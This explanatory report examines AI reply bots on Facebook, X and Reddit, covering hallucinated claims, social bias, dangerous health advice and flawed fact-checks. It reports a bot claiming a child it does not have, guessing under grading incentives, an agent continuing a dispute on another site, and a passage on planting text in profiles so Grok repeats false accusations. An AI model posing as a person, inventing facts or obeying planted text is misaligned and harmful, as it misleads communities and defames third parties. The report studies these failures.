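# Automated Replies in Online Communities: False Claims, Social Bias and Escalation

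## How an automated reply is made and posted

An automated reply is a public response that software writes or selects and then posts in an online community. The account or platform feature that posts it is a reply bot. WikiTextBot, an older and simpler reply bot on the discussion site Reddit, answered posts that linked to Wikipedia with a summary of the linked page. In the mid-2020s, the large platforms began using language models to reply. Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook, answers members' questions in some groups, and since March 2025 anyone on X (formerly Twitter) has been able to tag Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, and get an answer within a public conversation.

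A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word. Given "the café is closed on", it assigns a high probability to "Mondays" and a tiny one to "purple", adds a word, and predicts again until the reply is complete. A researcher of online communities, writing in The Conversation, compares the process to autocomplete and contrasts it with a search engine. Further training makes models good at following instructions and answering questions, but they still write by predicting likely words. The resulting text is usually true when the subject is well documented, but the training text may have contained almost nothing about a café in a small town, and the model will write about it just as fluently.

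A bad reply can state something false, treat people unequally, echo a community's prejudices, or make a quarrel worse. The fault often lies in the software around the model.

### From post to reply in six steps

Suppose a member of a town's discussion group posts a photograph of a dark café and writes that the owner, Karim Haddad, shut it after failing a health inspection. A second member tags a reply bot underneath and asks, "Is this true?" The process has six steps: trigger, gathering of context, writing, checking, posting, and readers' reactions.

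The trigger is the event or classifier decision that makes a bot respond. In the café thread, it is the tag. Some bots instead respond when a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories as a spam filter sorts mail, labels a post hostile. If the classifier flags "I would kill for one of their croissants" as a threat, that is a false positive, a harmless post wrongly flagged, and the bot will lecture someone who made no threat. Tags cause fewer mistaken replies, though people who tag a bot do not always want a serious answer. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 requests to Grok from its first twelve weeks on X, along with Grok's replies, and sorted the requests by purpose. Of these, 36.6% asked for information, 17.8% asked Grok to verify a claim, 9.9% were jokes and 0.4% were attempts to harass someone. About four in five came inside an existing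 thread, at a median of 5.18 hours after it began. The bot therefore usually replies late, after people have already made claims and taken sides.

Next the software gathers context, which is everything the model will read before it writes. That may include the tagged post, the thread above it, the profile of the person asking, and search results. Retrieval means searching the web or the platform and giving the model the results; for the café, it might fetch the county's inspection records. The software can make ordinary mistakes here, such as leaving out the photograph, fetching the record of a different café with the same name, or passing along ten comments that all repeat one rumour. Software can also search online communities. Facebook's AI Mode, for example, builds its answers from public posts, including posts in groups, and according to The Next Web's *Facebook now has an AI search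 engine*, Meta has not explained how it handles posts that users later made private. More context can still improve a reply. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports, from a test of replies to toxic messages, that fitting a reply to its context can make it more persuasive.

Then the model writes. It does so under a system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives it before any post reaches it, for example "Answer in two sentences and stay neutral." xAI, which now goes by SpaceXAI on the code-hosting site GitHub, publishes its prompts for the Grok bot there. Two of the faults that matter most enter at this step:

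- A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or that nothing available to it supports. "The café failed its inspection on 3 March" is one if no record in the context gives a date.
- Social bias means systematic differences in how replies treat or portray people according to group membership. If the bot brings up immigration when the owner's name is Haddad and never when it is Harris, its replies are biased, even if each one looks harmless when read alone.

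A few words in the system prompt can also make replies harmful. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without anyone prompting it to. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that an update had brought back old instructions, including "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and a line telling the model to reflect the tone of the post. During the 16 hours the update was live, Grok built on whatever hate speech the thread already contained. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Engadget that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. The problem arose from the combination of the prompt and a hostile thread, so an operator who had tested the model with only one of them could easily have missed it.

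An operator can check a draft before posting it, but can also skip this step. The least expensive check is a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate, usually from 0 to 1, of how likely a text is to come across as rude or hostile. "Thanks, that helps" might score 0.01 and "you are an idiot" 0.97. The operator picks a threshold and blocks any draft that scores above it. A low threshold blocks harmless drafts, and a high one lets veiled insults through. *Echoes of Norms* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in moderating human posts, where platforms that fear removing too much set cautious thresholds and then miss implicit hate.

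*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) gathered 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025 and ran an open-source toxicity classifier over Grok's replies. The classifier flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%, mostly for obscenity and casual insults. The true rate was probably higher, since X may have deleted the worst replies before the researchers could collect them. One example in the paper is a translation of a condolence message about floods in Nepal, which Grok filled with curses because a user asked for the style of Snoop Dogg. A courteous reply falsely telling the town that Mr Haddad failed his inspection would do much more damage, but its toxicity score would be close to zero. Because a toxicity score measures tone, the operator needs some other check for truth and fairness. Automatic grading also has trouble judging quality, and *Contextualized Counterspeech*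 found that the known limitations of automated metrics applied to its replies too.

Outside developers post replies through an API, the interface that lets programs use a platform, under conditions set by the platform. X's *Developer Guidelines* require automated accounts to carry a label, allow one reply per interaction, and require X's approval before an app posts AI-written replies. At this stage, a reply can appear under the wrong comment, be posted twice, or come from an unlabelled account that readers mistake for a human member of the community. Grok's median response time in Bobek and colleagues' data was 2.68 minutes, which leaves little time for a person to read the draft before it is posted.

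The last step is the reaction, in which people answer the reply. Their answers can become new triggers and context. Escalation is a rise in hostility that follows a reply, in the same thread or in a person's later posts. For example, Mr Haddad's daughter writes "Delete this lie", the bot repeats the claim more sharply, and three strangers join in. The error at this step is copying an angry user's style. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok occasionally did this. After a user swore at it, Grok correctly explained why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water, but used the user's own profanity. X tells developers that a bot must stop when a user says "stop".

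### Four kinds of reply bot

Reply bots differ most in what sets them off, and that largely settles who receives a reply without wanting one.

| Kind | What triggers it | Where the words come from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summoned | A user tags it | Usually a language model; some utilities only rearrange existing posts | Grok on X |
| Volunteered | A question goes unanswered, or a post matches a rule | A language model, or text that a rule copies | Meta AI in Facebook groups; WikiTextBot |
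| Sent to intervene | A classifier or moderator marks a post as hostile | Fixed messages, or a language model | Counterspeech bots |
| Agent with a standing account | Its own task or schedule | A language model | Agents that contribute to software projects |

Meta AI has the plainest trigger of the volunteered bots. Where the feature is on, it responds in a Facebook group if someone tags it or if a question has gone unanswered for an hour. The group's administrators can switch it off, but not all of them know that. In *Turn off Facebook Group AI*, Symonds (2025) describes finding an assistant named "Damien Fix" posting inaccurate answers in a group he administered. He kept deleting the answers until he found the setting.

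Bots that intervene in hostility mostly post counterspeech, a direct reply to a hateful or insulting post that tries to change the author's or the audience's behaviour. "My neighbours are from there and that isn't true of them" is counterspeech. Here the difference between writing and selecting needs some care. A bot with fixed messages picks from sentences that people wrote in advance. Other systems also select, but from a model's drafts. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024) sets out four methods:

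1. Prompt a model for one reply.
2. Prompt it for several and let classifiers choose the most relevant and diverse.
3. Train it further on pairs of hateful posts and human answers.
4. Train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that lead to a desired outcome.

All four produce model-written text, including the one with a selection step. A fixed message cannot contain a new hallucination, because its author chose the wording in advance. It can still appear under the wrong post or have the wrong tone for the thread, so nearly all of its risk comes from the trigger. With model-written text, the operator faces both that risk and the risk from the wording.

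An agent is a model that can take a series of actions with tools, such as posting, searching and publishing, with little supervision. An agent with a standing account can return to an argument the next day or carry it to another site, as one did after a volunteer on the plotting library matplotlib rejected its code. Cheaper programs run an account and leave bland comments under strangers' posts, often adding a question to keep the stranger talking. Willison (2026) notes that this product category is called "reply guy tools". X restricted them in February 2026. According to Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026), software on X's self-serve plans can now reply only to a post whose author has mentioned or quoted the account. Enterprise customers are exempt.

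### Why a public reply differs from a private chat

If a chatbot tells one person in private that the café failed its inspection, that person may doubt it, ask again, or forget it. The same sentence in the town's group has an audience. Most of these readers never post, but they may judge from the exchange what the group believes and tolerates. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people who usually stay silent in public discussions read counterspeech from a bot. They generally found it credible and took it as a sign of the community's norms. An audience also changes what people ask for. Migliarini and colleagues found users asking Grok to referee political disputes. One asked which of three candidates a Nigerian voter should choose on competence and credibility, and Grok named Peter Obi by "a narrow edge".

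An automated reply usually has a small audience. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median Grok reply drew 44 impressions and no likes, replies or reposts, but replies in *@GrokSet* averaged 38.8 likes. *@GrokSet* may lean towards busy threads, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but a gap that wide suggests that a few replies get most of the attention. An error rate averaged over all replies is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the few that many people read.

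A public reply may also concern a named third person, such as Mr Haddad, who is not in the conversation and may learn of the reply from a customer. The member who posted the photograph did not ask for a ruling either; someone else tagged the bot beneath the post. A private chat with an assistant has no one in either position.

A reply also has to fit the community's norms. Someone who seems to be asking for information may want company. The researcher in The Conversation has type 1 diabetes and follows groups where parents of newly diagnosed children ask how to cope. People who have coped with it themselves answer with sympathy. A bot that claimed the same experience would be, in the researcher's words, "borderline cruel", but the same bot might define a medical term without bothering anyone. No general rule about accuracy or politeness distinguishes these replies, so the operator has to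 know what the group is for.

### What simple bots did to conversation on Reddit

Automated replies can change a community even when nothing is wrong with them. The best evidence comes from data that predates today's reply bots. Hani Safadi, John Lalor and Nicholas Berente studied almost 70 million Reddit posts for "The Effect of Bots on Human Interaction in Online Communities" (*MIS Quarterly*, 2024). They chose communities where bot activity had grown between 2005 and 2019 and mapped who talked to whom as it grew, counting only exchanges between humans.

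The researchers separated "reflexive" bots, which post by a fixed rule, as WikiTextBot did, from "supervisory" bots, which enforce a community's rules, for instance by deleting posts. As reflexive bots became more active, people interacted with a wider range of others but had fewer back-and-forth exchanges. In the study's terms, direct reciprocity (you answer me and I answer you) fell and generalised reciprocity (you answer me and I answer someone else) rose. In Terry College of Business' *More chatter and less connection*, Lalor attributes this to bots now often replying where a second person might have started a real discussion.

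WikiTextBot took its summaries directly from Wikipedia, so invented facts are unlikely to have caused the pattern. However, the study is observational, and a subreddit that attracts bots may be changing in other ways, such as growing. The study also provides no direct evidence about bots that argue, sympathise or give verdicts, which WikiTextBot could not do. The finding on supervisory bots is more relevant to what happens when replies go wrong. Where those bots took over enforcement, the human members who had set and upheld the norms became less central to the community. An administrator like Symonds, who deletes wrong answers by hand, does the same kind of work as those members.

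## Invented experiences and invented facts

Unlike WikiTextBot, a reply bot that runs on a language model can make things up. Meta's assistant did so in two Facebook groups in April 2024.

In a private group for parents in New York City, someone asked about the city's gifted programmes for a "2e" ("twice exceptional") child, meaning one who is both academically gifted and disabled. The top-ranked comment, from Meta AI, began "I have a child who is also 2e". It praised the teachers at The Anderson School and mentioned "mixed reviews" of the programmes in one school district. 404 Media's *Facebook's AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* (2024) verified the post, which tens of thousands of members could see. Near Boston, a member of a group for swapping unwanted items asked for certain things. Exactly one hour later, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, Meta AI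 offered a "gently used" Canon camera and an almost new air conditioner "that I never ended up using".

The child, the camera and the air conditioner did not exist. When the parents confronted the bot, it apologised and wrote that it was "just a large language model". The comments later disappeared. Meta told the Associated Press that the technology was new and might not always give the intended response, and that the company was constantly working to improve it.

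### Why a made-up child was a likely answer

A language model gives a whole text a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

When the model writes a reply, "everything before it" includes the parent's question. The table uses made-up figures to show how the multiplication works for the first eight words of Meta AI's comment.

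| Next word | Other words that would fit | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | We, My, Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| have | had, know, would | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| a | two, one, experience | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| child | son, daughter, 2e | 0.3 | 0.036 |
| who | with, in, at | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| is | has, was | 0.8 | 0.014 |
| also | 2e, in, now | 0.2 | 0.003 |
| 2e | gifted, autistic | 0.7 | 0.002 |

One chance in 500 is high for one exact sentence, because thousands of others would have done as well, such as "My son is 2e" or "We went through this last year". Most of those also claim a child, since the people who answer such questions in these groups are parents. An honest reply might open with "I am a language". If "am" has a probability of 0.05 after "I", "a" has 0.2 after that, and "language" has one in 100,000, the probability of all four words, including "I", is about one in 25 million. It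 is this low because parents in these groups hardly ever introduce themselves that way. The researcher writing in The Conversation makes the same point about the swapping group, where the "autocomplete" answer to a request is an offer of something gently used.

None of the word probabilities multiplied together depends on whether the writer has a child. Each word also narrows what can follow. Once the reply has claimed to have a child in the gifted programme, the next sentence will probably describe how it went, and a parent describing that would name the school.

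Meta AI had further training on top of this, which is supposed to make a model likely to say "I'm a language model" when that is the right thing to say. That sentence became likely only after members objected, when the thread contained an accusation and an apology was the natural continuation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told the Associated Press that week that the assistant was loosening up, because some people had found the previous model "a little stiff and sanctimonious". Training a model to decline less often could plausibly produce more invented stories, though neither case proves that it did.

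Meta AI's rule of replying to questions left unanswered for an hour may have added to the problem. Some of these questions were just posted at a bad time of day, but others got no reply because no one in the group knew the answer. The rule will therefore tend to select questions on which little has been written.

### Why a model guesses

More often, the missing fact exists, but the model makes up a plausible substitute, such as a false date for an inspection at Mr Haddad's café. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

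Their explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A model that writes only true statements must in effect be able to tell true statements from false ones. So the researchers imagine a test in which they use the model's own probabilities to sort a mix of half true statements and half random errors. They prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on this test. The exact bound subtracts two terms. The first is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as a question about someone's birthday does. The second is small when the model's probabilities match those of its training text, which pretraining encourages.

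A model can learn to tell correct spelling from incorrect because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only know the ones it has seen. For such facts, the researchers show that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once to estimate the share not yet seen. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species that appear there only once, there is about a one in five chance that the next bird will be a species not yet in the notebook.

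In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give town meeting notes as one place where such one-off facts appear. Members of local groups exchange facts of this kind. The theory does not explain every error. Authors publicise their books and articles, so references should appear many times in training text, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

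The bound also applies only to models that have had no further training after pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain, and that models often fail to abstain because of how they are graded.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of a test's 100 questions, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a 10% chance of being right. If it always guesses, it would average 64 points and make 36 false statements. It would rank above a model that answers "I don't know" to those 40 questions, which gets 60 points and makes no false statements.

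A penalty for wrong answers changes the ranking. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p)L points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the guesser in the example falls to 28 points and the other model stays at 60. With a penalty of 3, guessing raises the expected score only when p is above 75%.

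The 2025 paper looked at ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. The 2026 paper tested how this kind of scoring affects the results of a fix. Four leading models each answered 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstained when their two answers to a question disagreed. Accuracy for Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%, which would lower its score on an ordinary leaderboard. But its scores with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of all questions. A company that chooses models by accuracy would therefore reject a change that removed about two-thirds of the false statements.

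Later work supports parts of this account but suggests that benchmarks are only one source of pressure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and the model learns from their ratings. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists several training methods that reward abstention, but the evaluations that go with them still score answers as right or wrong.

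*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether training teaches models to fabricate. The study put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to open models at successive stages of training. Invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training, the stage that turns a predictor into an assistant, to 56.7% after it. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the assistants but not in the three original base models. That fits the theory, because an invented reference looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't look it up. But contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, the rise was not greatest where fabrication was most tempting. Models that had only learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources, could produce the same results. Naboulsi's verdict on reward as the cause is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right, since the study never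 varied the reward.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can decide when to abstain. Their four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all of them still guessed so often that never answering would have scored higher. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the idea on smaller open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%, but then raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed almost nothing. The models also withheld many correct answers, since they were right on 35% to 61% of the questions when Moon forced them to reply. An operator who writes "reply only if you are 90% sure" into the system prompt of a cheap bot should not expect the percentage to make a difference. Rules for silence that the software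 enforces belong with the other checks on drafts.

### Mushrooms, pain relief and a newborn's fever

An automated reply about a camera that doesn't exist wastes someone's afternoon, but invented information in a group about health, drugs or wild food can injure people. Beginners who can't recognise a bad answer are the most likely to follow it.

In November 2024, a chatbot called FungiFriend appeared in the Northeast Mushroom Identification & Discussion group on Facebook, which had 13,500 members. A member asked it how to cook *Sarcosphaera coronaria*, a mushroom that accumulates arsenic and has caused at least one documented death. According to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group Immediately Gives Tips* (2024), the bot called it "edible but rare" and listed cooking methods that included "sautéing in butter". People once thought this mushroom was edible, so the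 model may have been repeating old advice rather than inventing it, but following the advice is equally dangerous in either case.

A volunteer moderator said that Meta had added the bot automatically and that the group was "most certainly removing it", which is the only remedy on record. Meta did not immediately respond to 404 Media.

On phones, Facebook showed the FungiFriend chatbot as the first option in the group, and conversations with it were private. Rick Claypool, a forager who works for the consumer group Public Citizen, told 404 Media that when someone gives poor advice in the open group, other members may correct it. A beginner who asks the bot because they are embarrassed to ask in public loses that protection. Public Citizen also argues that identification depends on seeing, smelling and touching a mushroom where it grows, and on knowing the region's species. A chatbot has at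 best a photograph and a description, so better factual recall would solve only part of the problem.

By October 2025, Reddit's app had begun to show "Related Answers" beneath discussions, using Reddit Answers, a feature that writes answers from users' posts. Under a thread in r/FamilyMedicine, a community about medical practice, it offered "Approaches to pain management without opioids". 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* (2025) reports that this answer suggested kratom, a plant extract that the US Food and Drug Administration warns can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction. A healthcare worker then tried other questions, and the answers suggested heroin for chronic pain and gave potentially dangerous advice on fever in newborns alongside some correct steps.

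The kratom advice came from a Reddit post. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* quotes the healthcare worker's account that the first post cited urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom. Retrieval worked as designed, since it found a relevant post and the model passed on its contents. The answer would have passed a check that tested only whether the sources supported it. In the original thread, readers can see a remedy's author, its votes and any angry replies, but much of that disappears when a model summarizes the post under a neutral heading.

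Moderators of several health communities complained that they could neither turn the feature off nor flag a bad answer. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* (2025) reports that Reddit stopped showing Related Answers on sensitive topics on the pages where people read discussions. Reddit did not say which topics it considered sensitive, and there was no sign that moderators would be able to turn the feature off. The change removed the worst part, the unrequested answers. But Reddit still decides where they appear, and the moderators of a medical community are better placed to make that decision.

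### How often current models make things up

The hallucination rate depends heavily on the questions. *HalluHard* (2026) is a deliberately difficult test of open-ended answers, with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Each has two follow-ups, so a model has to stay accurate over three turns. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of about 30% for the best performer, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. Without search, the same model's rate was around 60%, while GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had a rate of 38.2%. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks among likely words, made little difference.

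These figures don't mean that a third of a reply bot's comments are false. The questions are deliberately hard, and in the programming part, a single invented import or function call makes the whole response count as a hallucination. Newer models have also come out since. The benchmark is better evidence of the effect of search, which clearly halved the hallucination rate, though many hallucinations remained.

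Models have quickly improved at answering short factual questions. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, scores them by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. In November 2025, the firm reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong nearly as often as they were right (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with a score of 67 and 79% of answers correct.

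Those two numbers imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong and left about 9% neither right nor wrong. So it gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly. The model has far more knowledge than its predecessors and therefore guesses less often, but it still guesses when it lacks the answer. Another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the lowest rate of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly. An operator choosing a model for a group that asks about obscure local matters should probably give that rate more weight than overall accuracy.

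Search helps most when a reliable page exists and the software finds it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports a substantial gap between answers with search and answers from memory on Google's FACTS benchmark. Accuracy on tasks with images was below 50%, which matters for groups where people post photographs of mushrooms. Searching a curated database doesn't eliminate invented facts either. Naboulsi cites hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools that look up case law before they answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

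### False facts and false people

Search would not have helped the parent in New York, because no web page could have made Meta AI's claim to have a child true. Fetching similar threads from parents' groups would have filled the context with more first-person statements by parents about their own children.

A fact-check would have done little better. A fact-checker could look up whether The Anderson School takes part in the citywide gifted programme, and the reply might pass, but no record shows whether the writer's child was happy there. If a mother in the group had posted the same comment, all of it could have been true. The claim about the child was false because an automated system made it, which a fact-checker could not establish from the text alone.

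The theory has the same gap. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, explains that their framework counts whatever the source documents contain as fact. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. In a collection of parents' posts, "I have a child who is also 2e" would count as a fact if one parent had written it. Deleting every false statement from the training text would not remove that sentence, because it was true of its author. The scoring argument doesn't explain the invented child either. The argument is that a guess improves a model's expected score when it has some chance of being right, but a bot's claim to be a parent has none.

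False claims to be a person are nevertheless easier to catch than invented facts. Someone has to find the county's records to check the inspection date, but software can reject "my child", "my old camera" or "when I had this surgery" without any research, because it always knows that the account is a bot. A fact-check can't replace a filter for such claims. The filter would need some care with sentences like "I searched the county's records", which may be true of a bot with retrieval.

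An invented experience matters even when the advice is sound. The Conversation quotes Howard Rheingold's 1993 book on the WELL, an early online community where Rheingold asked about a tick on a baby's scalp. The answer came quickly, but Rheingold also valued the security of knowing that real people, most of them parents, were there at any hour. A bot that poses as a parent can reply as quickly, but it can't provide real people to turn to.

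Labels on automated accounts address part of this problem. The comment in the New York group carried the name "Meta AI", so a parent who noticed the name could conclude that the commenter's child was invented, but had no way to tell whether the praise for the school had any factual basis.

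## Repeating false claims when asked to check a post

A parent who noticed the name "Meta AI" could dismiss the bot's story about an invented child. Seeing a bot's name helps less when someone has asked the bot to judge another person's claim. On X, anyone can tag Grok, or the bot of the AI search company Perplexity, under a post and ask whether it is true. If the bot confirms a false post, readers see what looks like a second, neutral source.

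Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to the two bots between February and September 2025, mostly about politics, economics and current events. Indicator's report on the same work gives a total of almost 1.4 million. Both say these requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots. Bobek and colleagues found a much higher share for Grok, 17.8%, but they sampled all languages, covered only the first twelve weeks, and may have counted as verification some requests that the other team did not.

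### How a false claim gets through

The best-documented errors come from the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, collected about 450,000 posts that Grok made in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June. The lab used the model GPT-4.1 to pick out nearly 130,000 posts about the conflict. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* reports that almost half of the posts about the conflict concern misinformation and verification. It does not name the version of Grok.

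An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion Airport in Tel Aviv, reached 6.8 million views. The uploader dared people to check it with Grok, and Grok answered that it was "likely fabricated". Other users kept asking, and Grok replied 312 times. Before a corrective note appeared under the video, 31% of the replies said it showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Including the few that placed the damage at another airport, 34% accepted it as real.

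Some of these errors began with a misreading of the image. Grok identified writing in the video as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only writing was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Once the wrong place name was in the reply, Grok based further claims on it, much as Meta AI had done after claiming to have a child.

Other errors began with search. Some replies attributed the damage to a real Houthi missile attack on Ben Gurion Airport on 4 May. Grok also accepted a fake video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, citing coverage from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The coverage was accurate, but reports that missiles have hit a city can't establish that a particular clip is real. Filtering out unreliable websites would not have prevented these errors.

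Such a filter would help more where bad sources outnumber good ones. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. This is usually the case when news first breaks. In the town's discussion group, the first hour of posts about the dark café would come from people who had heard the rumour, and the county's inspection record might not be online yet. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that people who turned to a chatbot for verification during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025 encountered more falsehoods.

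The balance of sources also varies by language. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 AI tools with ten false pro-China claims. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, report that the tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. They attribute the gap to the sources and systems the tools rely on in each language. Just over half of the requests in Bobek and colleagues' sample were in languages other than English, so Renault and colleagues' English-language data may miss some of the cases where checks are least reliable.

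A bot that finds no good source could decline to give a verdict, and chatbots used to do this more often. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports two NewsGuard audits. In August 2024, chatbots refused 31% of prompts and spread a false claim in response to 18%. A year later, when they could search the web, they refused none and spread a false claim in response to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that web access and fewer refusals made the chatbots more useful for some prompts.

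Refusals alone account for part of that rise. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts, so 26% of their answers (18/69) repeated false claims. If they had answered the other 31% equally well, the overall rate would have risen from 18% to 26%, which is a little under half of the increase. The rest may have come from harder questions or from what the searches returned.

Grok did avoid confirming one claim in the DFRLab study. A post seen more than four million times alleged that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli asset and safe in Israel. Its author had posted the same thing earlier as an April Fool's joke. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies and found that they consistently described the claim as impossible to verify. One likely reason is that nobody had published anything that could pass for confirmation, whereas real news of missile strikes was easy to find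 and could seem to confirm the fake videos.

### Different answers to the same question

Grok sometimes gave contradictory answers about the airport video within a minute of each other. It also gave two users opposite answers about whether an account named Daily Iran Military was the official account of Iran's military. A model generates text partly at random, and search results change as news develops, so identical questions can get different answers.

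If each reply about the airport had a 31% chance of confirming the video, the chance that exactly one of two people got a confirmation was 2 × 0.31 × 0.69, or about 43%. Someone who wants to believe the video can keep asking and share a screenshot of the answer they like. Kalai and colleagues' fix for short factual questions is to abstain when two draft answers disagree. If the errors in the two drafts were independent, this would have reduced confirmations to 0.31 × 0.31, or about 10% of requests, but the bot would have had to give no answer to about 43%.

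Because answers vary, a careful user can also benefit from asking again. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually produces a better response. Few people on X seem to do this. In Bobek and colleagues' data, 76.8% of users tagged Grok just once. That figure is probably too high, because the data are a random sample of replies and could easily miss a user's second request. The sample contains 169,137 exchanges from twelve weeks, while DFRLab's tool counted some 450,000 Grok posts in four days.

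### Text planted for the bot

People can also write text for a bot to find and repeat. In August 2026, X users got Grok to baselessly accuse Elon Musk, whose company makes it, of viewing child sexual abuse material, and to call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok was repeating inflammatory text from user profiles. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report by the technology site Futurism, says users had in effect forced the model to repeat what they had written there.

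A prompt injection is text meant to change what a model does, placed in material the model will read. Grok used this term when users asked it to explain the posts. Its explanation may be right, but it is also the output of a language model and does not replace an account from the company's engineers.

The users apparently asked Grok to repeat the accusation, so the episode doesn't show that Grok investigated it and found it credible. But the same route could distort a real check. A model receives its system prompt, the question, the thread and any profiles as one text, and it can treat a stranger's words as an instruction or an established fact. Someone who had fallen out with Mr Haddad could write in a profile that the county had confirmed the failed inspection. If the software passed that profile to the model, the bot could repeat the claim in the town's group, and readers wouldn't know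 where it came from.

If the operator left profiles out of the context for a fact-check, text planted in them would not reach the bot, and the check would lose little. The operator can't leave out the post or the thread, though, and these can also contain planted text. A thread can influence a bot even when nobody has planned it, as happened with Grok's extremist posts in July 2025.

### What agreement with fact-checkers measures

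Renault and colleagues compared the bots' verdicts with those of human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's verdicts agreed with the humans' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so Grok's disagreements with them can't all be counted as errors. Grok will have been right in some of these cases, and others will be differences of degree, such as "false" versus "misleading".

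Grok's score of 54.5 is about 85% of the human benchmark of 64.0, and Perplexity reached about 90%. These ratios are less impressive than they sound. If there are three possible verdicts (true, false and something in between), a bot that picked one at random would agree with a fact-checker a third of the time and so reach 52% of the benchmark.

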